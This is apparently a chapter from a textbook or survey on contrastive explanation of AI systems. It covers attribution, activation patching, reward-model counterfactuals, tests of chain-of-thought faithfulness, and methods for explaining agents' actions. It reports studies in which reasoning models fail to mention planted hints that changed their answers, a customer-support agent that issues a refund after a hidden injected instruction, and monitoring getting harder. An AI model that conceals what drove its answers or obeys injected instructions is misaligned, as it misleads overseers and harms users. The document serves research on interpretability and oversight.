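Real answers usually lack the obvious foil that short test sentences have. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain failures on four standard benchmarks, covering instruction-following, mathematics, coding and long AI agent tasks. They looked for the earliest token at which the model left a correct path. Four language models proposed candidate tokens, and people checked those that at least two of the models agreed on.

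The foil was the highest-ranked alternative token that, when substituted for the wrong token, put the answer back on a correct path. The wrong token's score also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, so that rounding errors could not account for the difference. Only 17% of failures on the agent tasks met all these conditions, compared with about 20% on coding, 21% on instruction-following and 41% on mathematics.

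For these cases, Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score difference among the model's internal states, layer by layer, back to the input tokens. In one case, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", a small model wrote a comma instead of "and". The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma as it should have, although it did in a larger model from the same family.

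In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, the researchers could see a reason for the model's failure from the input attributions alone. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. On average, blanking out about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from making the mistake, which is better evidence that those tokens contributed to it than a plausible-looking heat map.

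Tan and colleagues could not explain many mathematical errors, even after tracing influence between layers. When computing 1.0175²⁰, one model wrote "1.4" and then 0, but the next digit should have been 1. No word in the prompt explains this kind of error. They suggest looking at individual neurons, which they have not yet done systematically.

Tan and colleagues studied models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. A more basic limitation is that the foil has to be a single token. When an evaluator expected a refusal and got detailed instructions, the foil they have in mind is a whole reply. The two replies might first differ in starting with "Sure" rather than "I", and explaining that choice may not tell the evaluator what they want to know. Tan and colleagues also recognise that their method misses failures that build up over several steps, and they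 propose contrasting phrases or reasoning steps instead.

### Activation patching

Attribution estimates what matters inside a model, and activation patching tests it by intervening. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. The experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. This is like setting the screener's internal "hold back" flag to a chosen value, except that the new value comes from a real run on a different input.

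Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate the method with two prompts that are as similar as possible:

1. The model runs on a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris".
2. It runs on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome".
3. It runs on the target prompt again, but with one activation replaced by the corresponding activation from the first run.

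In one patching example, replacing the target prompt's layer-20 activation at the end of the landmark's name with the source prompt's activation changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The source prompt's activation was therefore sufficient to produce that prompt's answer in the target prompt. Patching is contrastive because the two prompts supply the fact and the foil. Words that the prompts share, such as "is in", cannot explain the difference between their answers.

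Researchers usually measure the effect as a fraction. Let m be the score of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The patch score is then:

(m after patching − m for the target) / (m for the source − m for the target)

If m is 4 for the source, −4 for the target and 2 after patching, the score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch produced three quarters of the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that scores can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch can push the model the opposite way or overshoot. It recommends adding other kinds of intervention, repeating the test on new families of prompts, and patching unrelated activations as a control.

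Patching one component at a time doesn't show whether that component's measured effect would stay the same if another component changed too, a question Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) raise in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* For the payment screener, adding up the separate effects of changing the account's age and the address would wrongly predict that changing both does nothing.

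To detect such interactions, Kadu and colleagues compare four outputs. Y(u, v) is the output when the first component has the replacement value u and the second has v, and 0 means that a component keeps its original value:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero if the second component has the same effect whether or not the first has changed. For the screener, where a hold counts as 1 and a pass as 0, T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. In a neural network, patching the first component usually changes the second as well, so ordinary patching doesn't supply Y(u, 0) or Y(u, v). To measure them, the experimenter has to set both components.

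Kadu and colleagues also calculate how much single patches can miss in an idealised case. They assume that the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' values, and that each component affects later ones linearly. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching one component at a time determines only 7 combinations of them, leaving 3 (30%) undetermined. With five components, 40 of 56 (71.4%) are undetermined.

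Their test on a real model was more reassuring. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier researchers had traced this to several attention heads, the components that move information between words. One group copies "Mary" into the output, while another makes the copying heads attend less to "John", which appears twice. In a typical run, changing a head in the second group altered the effect of a copying head by only 2.62% of its usual size. The largest change in a typical run was 17.4%.

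A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. But the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those effects were too close to numerical noise, so the researchers treat the whole result as exploratory. The result also concerns one well-studied mechanism in a very small model. The experimenters fixed the copying head's output, so the test does not cover how the other heads change what it would normally write.

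Patching has practical limits for evaluators too. Tan and colleagues point out that a suitable pair of prompts is often hard to construct for a real failure. Even a clean result mainly shows where the information that made the difference is located, and an evaluator still has to work out what the model will do with other prompts. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students. Most of those who finished found something interesting in a model's internal states but struggled to design experiments that would support general conclusions. The tool that followed lets people patch activations by dragging them across a screen. A study with 61 non-experts could not establish whether the tool taught them more than an existing educational tool.

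### Why a reward model prefers one response

For some language models, the contrast is already part of the output. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. It gives each response a score, and developers use the scores to train other models. A single score means little by itself, but the question "why did this response score higher than that one?" has a clear fact and foil.

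In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) explain why a reward model prefers one response to another by rewriting the responses along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response, then edits the response around those words to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If the edit reverses the reward model's preference, the new response is a counterfactual. If the preference stays the same despite the edit, the new response is a semifactual.

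In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model scores advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend higher than a vague suggestion to read a book. Making the good advice vaguer lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the book suggestion. Changing "practise with" to "copy from" drops it below the book suggestion. For this pair, the edit that encouraged cheating affected the score more than the loss of detail did.

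The method found an edit to each response that reversed the preference in 69% of comparisons from a harmlessness dataset and 80% from a helpfulness dataset. On a third dataset, with much longer responses, it succeeded in only 33%. Two methods that edited responses without using named attributes never succeeded in more than 26% of comparisons, mainly because they rarely improved the rejected response enough.

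Counting how often changes to each attribute reverse the preference gives a profile of the reward model. Jiang and colleagues tested three small models, one of which was trained on the harmlessness data. On that data, its profile differed clearly from the others', and making its preferred responses more harmful often reversed its choice. This matches a difference in training that the researchers knew about, which gives some independent support for the method.

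The method can also distinguish models that agree for different reasons. Two reward models preferred a response that avoided giving out private information about a phone number. Editing any one of the response's tone, relevance, assertiveness, sensitivity or informativeness reversed the first model's preference. The second model had trained on the harmlessness data. Of the five edits that lowered its score most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis. An evaluator who saw only the original choices would have had no reason to treat the models differently.

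In another case, the model trained on harmlessness data correctly preferred a response that declined to help someone bet on dog fights. But it scored that response higher when an edit made the response disrespectful or added false information. Adding details about how to spot a winning dog to the rejected response also raised its score, once above that of the preferred response. The researchers found similar problems, especially the preference for disrespectful edits, in two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

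An edit may change more than the attribute it targets. A response rewritten to be less informative will often be shorter, so a change in the reward model's score might be due to length. The list of attributes also has to include those the evaluator has overlooked. Developers can adapt the list to their data, so it is best to include some attributes that nobody expects to matter.

### Reasoning before the answer and accounts after it

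Language models can also explain their outputs in words. Many write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can ask for an explanation afterwards. Because a model generates each token from the text so far, reasoning written beforehand can help cause the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

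An explanation given after an answer cannot have influenced it, so it can only be a more or less accurate report of how the model reached that answer. There is some reason to think models could produce accurate reports. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, cite a 2024 experiment in which a model predicted its own output for a given input better than another model could. But they also cite work from 2019 in which trivial changes to a prompt led models to give directly contradictory explanations, so a model that can report accurately may not always do so.

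### Planted hints

Researchers usually cannot check a self-explanation against the true cause of an answer, because they don't know the true cause. The planted-hint test avoids this problem by adding a cause:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

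If adding a hint to the prompt changes a model's answer from A to B, the hint is a but-for cause of B, and A is the foil. A faithful explanation of why the model answered B rather than A has to mention the hint, however good the other arguments for B are.

According to Young, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that gave the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

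These percentages depend partly on who or what does the checking. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, the methods' overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between some methods was barely better than chance. Small differences between models, or between studies with different checkers, therefore mean little.

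Using a keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. The keywords can also appear in reasoning that mentions the hint without saying that it affected the answer. Either way, an evaluator who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

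A good result on this test applies only to the kinds of influence that researchers planted. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The test also requires written reasoning, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without any.

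### Training models to report what influenced them

Hase and Potts try to make written reasoning more faithful through Counterfactual Simulation Training. They reward reasoning that helps a second language model, the simulator, to predict what the first model will answer when the input changes. The simulator sees the original question, reasoning and answer, then the changed question. Its prediction is either right or wrong:

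F = 1 if g(x₀, r₀, y₀, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the simulator; x₀, r₀ and y₀ are the original question, reasoning and answer; x′ is the changed question; and y′ is the first model's actual answer to x′.

In the main version, the original question contains a hint and the changed question does not. If the simulator predicts incorrectly, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the hint influenced it, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Falsely claiming that a hint had an influence also misleads the simulator, so the model cannot succeed just by mentioning every hint.

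One test question asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that the writer's husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model reasoned that the act was minor, did not mention the user's opinion in its reasoning, and answered no. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong, said it would go along with the user's view, and again answered no. The model was as deferential as before, but a reader could now predict that it would have answered yes without the user's remark. Hase and Potts intend this, since their method rewards accurate reporting regardless of which evidence the model uses.

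The measure of success is the square root of the product of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that never suspected a hint would score zero. On four datasets, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b raised this measure by 31 to 48 points. On one dataset, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Simply instructing a model to reason faithfully worked much less well, although describing the test to the model did help. Training usually reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers by 1 or 2 points.

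Training improved the simulator's accuracy much less, by about 2 points, for more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. On two of the four datasets, part of this gain came from the reasoning. On the other two, the model's answers had just become easier to predict without reading the reasoning. A fifth dataset, which tests factual knowledge, showed no improvement.

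This weaker result matters more to an evaluator who doesn't know what to look for. Hase and Potts kept only the general changes where the simulator's own answer differed from the first model's, so the simulator had to rely on the reasoning to predict behaviour it would not have expected. An evaluator with a mistaken picture of a system has to do the same. Learning to report hints did not carry over to these cases, which suggests the training teaches models to disclose particular kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

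The effect of training even failed to carry over fully from hints for an answer to hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. In one experiment, training raised the measure from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Contrastive questions often depend on this sort of evidence. An evaluator who asks "why B rather than A?" may need to know what counted against A, and the trained models were still poor at reporting it.

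## Explaining an agent's choice of actions

An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal and reacts to what happens, whereas the payment screener decides each case from the details of a single payment. Suppose the bank hands its held payments to an agent that can phone the customer, request documents by post, release a payment or refuse it. The agent must close every case by Friday. On Monday it requests documents for one payment. By Friday none have arrived, and it refuses the payment.

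The question "why did it refuse?" has several kinds of true answer. The agent refused partly because of its surroundings, since no documents had arrived, partly because its goal included a deadline, and partly because it had earlier chosen to write to the customer instead of phoning.

The foil again determines which answer is relevant. The missing documents explain why the agent refused the payment rather than releasing it, while the deadline explains why it refused rather than waiting another week. If the evaluator's foil is a whole course of action, such as phoning on Monday and releasing the payment the same day, the explanation has to go back to Monday's decision.

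### Action influence models

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good results. It produces a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation. The policy is often a neural network that nobody can read. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains such agents with an action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow between variables is labelled with an action.

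The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. Building supply depots or barracks increases their numbers, which affect the size of the army when the agent trains units. The size of the army then affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys when it attacks. People draw these effects as arrows by hand, and the software learns an equation for each arrow from records of the agent's play during training.

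The software answers "why did you do that?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward. If the chain is long, it keeps only the variable that the action changes directly and the variables just before the reward. The explanation for building a supply depot is that more depots lead to a larger army, which destroys more of the enemy.

To answer "why not build barracks?", it compares two situations:

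1. It records the current one, with one depot, two barracks and 22 army units.
2. It uses the equations to work out the best conditions for choosing barracks, which include three depots.
3. It drops every value that is the same in both, following Lipton's Difference Condition. Only the number of depots remains.

A template turns this into the explanation that building a depot is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The explanation leaves out the number three, which would help someone predict when the agent will switch to barracks.

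The graph describes how actions affect the game, not how the policy picks them. As a check, the researchers used the model to predict the agent's next action, assuming that the agent tries to act optimally. The predictions were up to 95% accurate for the StarCraft agent, but the best results on five simpler tasks ranged from 57% to 86%. Where the assumption is false, the explanation justifies the agent's choice without describing what caused it.

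Madumal and colleagues also tested the explanations on 120 online participants in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask "why" or "why not" about its actions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

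| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.5 |
| Names a variable the action is likely to increase | 9.0 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.2 |
| Causal | 10.9 |

People without explanations learned very little from watching, since answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points. Participants scored higher with the standard causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with single-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The gain over no explanation equaled slightly more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Scores with the more detailed version were not significantly better than with either alternative. Participants found the standard causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the single-variable ones, but did not trust the agent significantly more.

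Some of the gain may have come from learning how the game works rather than how this agent plays it. Participants' self-rated StarCraft experience had no detectable relation to their scores, which is some evidence against this. The test also covered only the agent's ordinary play, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help people notice an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

### Experimenting on agents

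An evaluator can change an agent's surroundings to test whether it pursues its intended goal. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) describes a method that doesn't require access to the agent's internals. The analyst runs the agent in a simulator that can rewind to any step, change something and continue. The analyst then chooses a few meaningful variables, writes down a causal model linking them, and estimates its probabilities from many runs, including runs with interventions. Finally, the analyst uses the model to answer questions about the agent and checks the answers in the simulator.

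One of their six cases is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end. In the mazes the analyst observes, the floor is always sand when the pill is on the left and grass when it is on the right. Agent A trained only on mazes like these, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill. Both agents reach the pill almost every time, so the analyst has no reason to prefer one from watching them. The analyst then moves the pill or changes the floor at random.

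| How often the agent's turn matches | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the pill, when the analyst only watches | 99–100% | 100% |
| the pill, when the analyst places it | 47–54% | 100% |
| the floor, when the analyst sets it | 99–100% | 50–52% |

Agent A follows the floor and ignores the pill. Two formulas show why observation hides this. Here f stands for the type of floor, and "do" marks an intervention:

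P(left | pill left) = Σ_f P(left | f, pill left) × P(f | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | f, pill left) × P(f)

The results for the observed mazes and for the mazes where the analyst places the pill differ only in how much weight each type of floor gets. In the observed mazes, a pill on the left always comes with a sand floor, so only agent A's behaviour on sand counts. When the analyst places the pill, sand and grass count equally, and agent A turns the wrong way on nearly all the grass floors.

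If we explained the agents' choices by their intended goal, we would conclude that both turned left because the pill was there. For agent A, that explanation is plausible but false. Moving the pill reveals the problem but not its source, which Déletang and colleagues warn can be much harder to find. In this example, the analyst already suspected that the floor was the source.

In another case, an agent's earlier actions caused its later ones. A tile at the start of a maze indicated which end held the reward, but the agent could not see the tile once it had moved on. An agent with no internal memory still reached the correct end about 98% of the time. It walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position indicated which end to choose. When the analysts pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along, it almost always failed, while an agent with memory still succeeded.

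These environments are tiny, and the method depends on having a simulator. Without one, an analyst can only reason from data about similar agents. Déletang and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the resulting claims about what the agent would have done.

### Letting a language model choose the experiments

Someone has to decide which changes to try. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give this job to a language model. Their system, AXIS, answers questions about agents that share an environment, such as cars on a road. The language model can send four kinds of query to a simulator:

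- **add** puts in a new agent with a given starting point and goal.
- **remove** takes an agent out from the start.
- **whatif** makes an agent carry out a particular manoeuvre at a particular time.
- **what** looks up an agent's state or action at a particular time.

The simulator runs the changed scene, and the software converts the result to text. The language model drafts an explanation and can send another query, for up to ten rounds, before it writes a final version. In one scene, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. When the simulator removes vehicle 1, or stops it from merging, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so vehicle 1's merging was a but-for cause of the lane change.

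The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenes, with up to three questions about each. They compared its explanations with those the same language models wrote without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, acted as the audience. It rated the explanations and used them to predict a vehicle's goal and next action, choosing from four options for each. With no explanation, it got 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions right.

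| Model writing the explanation | Goals predicted: alone → with AXIS | Actions predicted: alone → with AXIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Goal prediction improved for four of the five models, but action prediction improved for two and got worse for three. The standard errors are about 10 or 11 percentage points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. Claude also compared each explanation with an expert's and rated the AXIS versions more correct for every model, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. That comparison is biased towards AXIS, because the researchers reported the best-rated explanation from all its rounds. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is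 a biased judge of what people would prefer, and plan a study with people.

Rerunning the scene gives AXIS better evidence of what caused an action than a language model's guess. But the evidence covers only the changes the model requests, and all four queries it can use concern vehicles. If a car's steering depended on the road surface, as agent A's turns depended on the floor, AXIS could not test for this.

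### Beliefs, desires and a shorter answer

Some agents' actions can be explained without experiments because the agents' designers have written down the reasons for them. One example is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that stores facts as "beliefs" and goals as "desires". A tree lists the possible ways to reach each goal and the conditions for using them. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses this tree to answer contrastive questions.

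In one example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. The full explanation for fetching that card has six parts:

- it has the goal of getting kitchen coffee
- its own card is available
- a staff card is available
- Ann, whose office has the other free coffee, is out
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
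- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, only two of these reasons remain: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one. The software removes reasons above the point in the tree where the two options separate, because they apply equally to both. It removes fewer reasons when the foil is more distant, such as buying coffee from the shop. If the user names no foil, the software combines the answers for all possible foils.

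Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer, so the difference kept growing.

People's preference between full explanations and shorter, contrastive ones varied by scenario. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none, and everyone compared both kinds at the end. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two.

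The explanations in Winikoff's supplement suggest why. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." Its foil was tossing the pancake, so it left out that the first side was ready. When the drone flew towards a charging station, the foil was charging immediately, so the contrastive explanation was that the drone wasn't at the station yet. A reader wondering why it was going there at all needed to know that its battery was low, which only the full explanation included. Winikoff suggests a mismatched foil as the likely reason in the pancake case and recommends letting users state their own foil.

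Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale for both systems. Neither kind led to significantly different trust than no explanation. In the spatula and charging-station scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence.

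The comparison of trust in the drone has another problem, because the full explanation contained an error in two of the three scenarios. It mentioned a task to guide a responder, although the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions omitted this error, which may have given them an advantage. Higher trust was appropriate in all six scenarios because the systems behaved sensibly. More importantly for evaluators, the study therefore cannot show whether either kind of explanation would help people reject a bad action.

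### Imposing the alternative on a plan

An automated planner receives a model of the available actions, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer questions about such plans by making the planner adopt the user's alternative:

1. The user asks a question, such as "why request documents on Monday rather than phone?"
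2. The software turns the foil into a constraint, here that the agent must phone on Monday.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model and runs the planner again.
4. The user compares the two plans and can add further constraints.

If the new plan makes three other cases miss Friday's deadline, for example because the bank has only one phone line, those missed deadlines explain the original choice. If the new plan is just as good, the user learns that the original choice had no advantage, and if it is better, the user has found a fault in the original plan.

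This kind of answer gives the consequences of the foil, but Lipton's condition requires a cause in the history of the actual choice. The consequences are part of that history only if the planner rejected the foil because of them. Krarup and colleagues recognise that their explanations do not cover how the planner searched. They also assume that the user's understanding of the goal and of what the actions do matches the planner's model, and that the two differ mainly in preferences and constraints. An evaluator who is wrong about what an action does may be surprised by the new plan without learning why.

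The constraints come from questions that people asked. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions, about 90% of which were contrastive. In 75 questions, the most common type, people asked why the plan included an action at all. In another 35, they asked why it used one action rather than another.

The researchers designed the study for people who already know the planning model well. They report that when engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first mostly asked general questions to check their understanding of the model, and later asked more often about particular actions. An evaluator who is new to a system may therefore need answers that this method doesn't provide.

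Sometimes the planner finds no plan that satisfies the constraint. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies this problem in systems that combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a car's speed. No algorithm can decide in every such case whether a plan exists, so a failed search might mean that the foil is impossible or only that the planner missed it. Sarwar's software tries to prove that no plan exists within set limits. An explainer should make clear whether it has proved the foil impossible or only failed to find a plan, because an evaluator would learn very different things from the two results.

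### Language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses its actions by generating text. It usually comes with no causal graph, goal tree or planning model. Its goal is stated in its prompt, but that stated goal may not be what drives its actions. Each step can depend on anything earlier in the transcript. Someone could ask it for its beliefs and desires, but the reply would be a self-explanation, which may not be faithful to how it chose its actions.

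Experiments carry over better, because they require only a way to rerun the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund is not to blame, because the agent had already made the decision. Shah reports that language models that read such transcripts and name the responsible step are at best about 14% accurate on a standard benchmark.

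Shah's tool goes back to one step, has the same model choose again from the same transcript, and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times and measures how often the outcome is bad. Redoing an early choice also means redoing every later one. Suppose the agent decides on a refund in half of the reruns. Redoing that decision halves the rate of bad outcomes, but so does redoing the harmless choice to look up the order, because the agent then has to decide on the refund again. Redoing the choice to issue the refund makes no difference. The tool therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome.

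This rule can't divide the blame when a failure needs two bad steps. For such cases, the tool calculates each step's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over the possible combinations of other steps held fixed. In a constructed example where two of three steps had to go wrong to cause the failure, those two received 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step received about 0. The total was close to the known value of 0.91.

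Shah validated the tool only on small artificial examples and reports no score for it on the benchmark. The method also excludes real tools with side effects, because rerunning a refund would pay it again. Redrawing steps can detect only mistakes that the agent makes some of the time. If the hidden instruction produces a refund in every rerun, redrawing a step never changes the outcome, so no step appears responsible.

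To find a consistent cause, an evaluator has to change what the agent saw, for example by deleting the hidden instruction. Shah's tool allows this too. In a similar test for search agents, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten documents from a list of search results, replays the run from that point, and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That attribution is safe only if the replay would have matched the original run with the document left in, and Shah notes that the outputs of commercially hosted models can vary even with random sampling turned off. Repeated runs with and without the document would separate its effect from this variation.

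*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses randomness in another way. It generates the actions that would have followed a different prompt, using a sampling method that keeps them close to the original actions when the prompt changes only slightly. Its causal model consists of the prompt, the actions, the environment's feedback and the final report. An evaluator could use such a model to ask what a differently worded request would have led to.

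Researchers can also intervene on an agent's written reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a reasoning step with one that contradicts it and checks whether the final answer changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserts the runner-up action into the reasoning. This always changed the agent's preferred action when the agent gave its eventual action a probability below 70%, but did so only 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. The reasoning therefore influences the choice, but less so once the agent strongly favours an action.

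None of this fully answers a contrastive question, such as why the agent issued a refund rather than passing the case to a person. As with a plan, the evaluator can force the agent to pass the case on and compare the results, but this only shows what would have followed from the alternative. To explain why the agent chose the refund, the evaluator must find a change to the transcript that leads the agent to pass the case on without being forced.

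These experiments are also limited by the outcome they measure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that delete or replace a step and rerun the agent. These methods typically measure whether the agent completed its goal. By that measure, the bank's agent would succeed if it closed every case by Friday, even if it did so by refusing every customer whose documents were late. An evaluator could count wrongful refusals instead, but would first have to think of looking for them.

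## Testing an explanation by whether it improves predictions

Researchers can test any explanation, whichever method produced it, by checking whether it helps an observer predict the system's behavior. The observer sees an input, the system's output and a changed version of the input, and predicts the output for the changed version, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation has improved their understanding of the system, they should get more predictions right with it. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer given an explanation can make these predictions. The observer can be a person or another language model, and the choice matters a great deal.

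### How the test developed

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and says how the input would have to change to produce a different output named by the experimenter. This is a contrastive question with the foil supplied, such as "what would have to change for this payment to pass?" for the payment screener.

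Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the second task around. They edited the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the model's output, which is easier to run on a large scale than collecting people's own edits. They also closed several loopholes in earlier experiments:

- In the forward task, they tested people on different examples from the ones they explained, because an explanation often gives away the output it explains.
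- They measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They balanced the cases on which the model was right and wrong, so that people could not succeed by giving the correct answer.
- They required a prediction for every input, so that a method offering very narrow rules gained nothing from the cases people would have skipped.

With these controls in place, few explanations helped. The researchers collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 students about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for income records, using five explanation methods. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). A method that compares an input with a typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by almost 10 points (p = 0.032). The other 18 comparisons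 showed no clear improvement. Among 20 comparisons, about one would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to the explanations language models give for their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it led readers to expect the wrong answer to the second question.

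The researchers' main measure, precision, is the share of changed questions on which the model's answer matches what a person infers from the explanation:

precision = (1 / |C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C\* is the set of changed questions that the explanation allows a person to answer, h(x′) is the person's inference about question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The sum counts how often the person's inference matches the model's answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in C\* are more varied. "Humans do not eat meat" would score higher on generality than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it applies to more kinds of question.

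Precision was only about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers. It did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to produce explanations that people like might not improve precision. But precision can detect bad explanations. It fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen.

The 80% figure has no baseline. An observer who saw no explanation, but knew that GPT-4 usually answers such questions correctly, might have done as well.

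### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, include the missing baseline. They use two formulas:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

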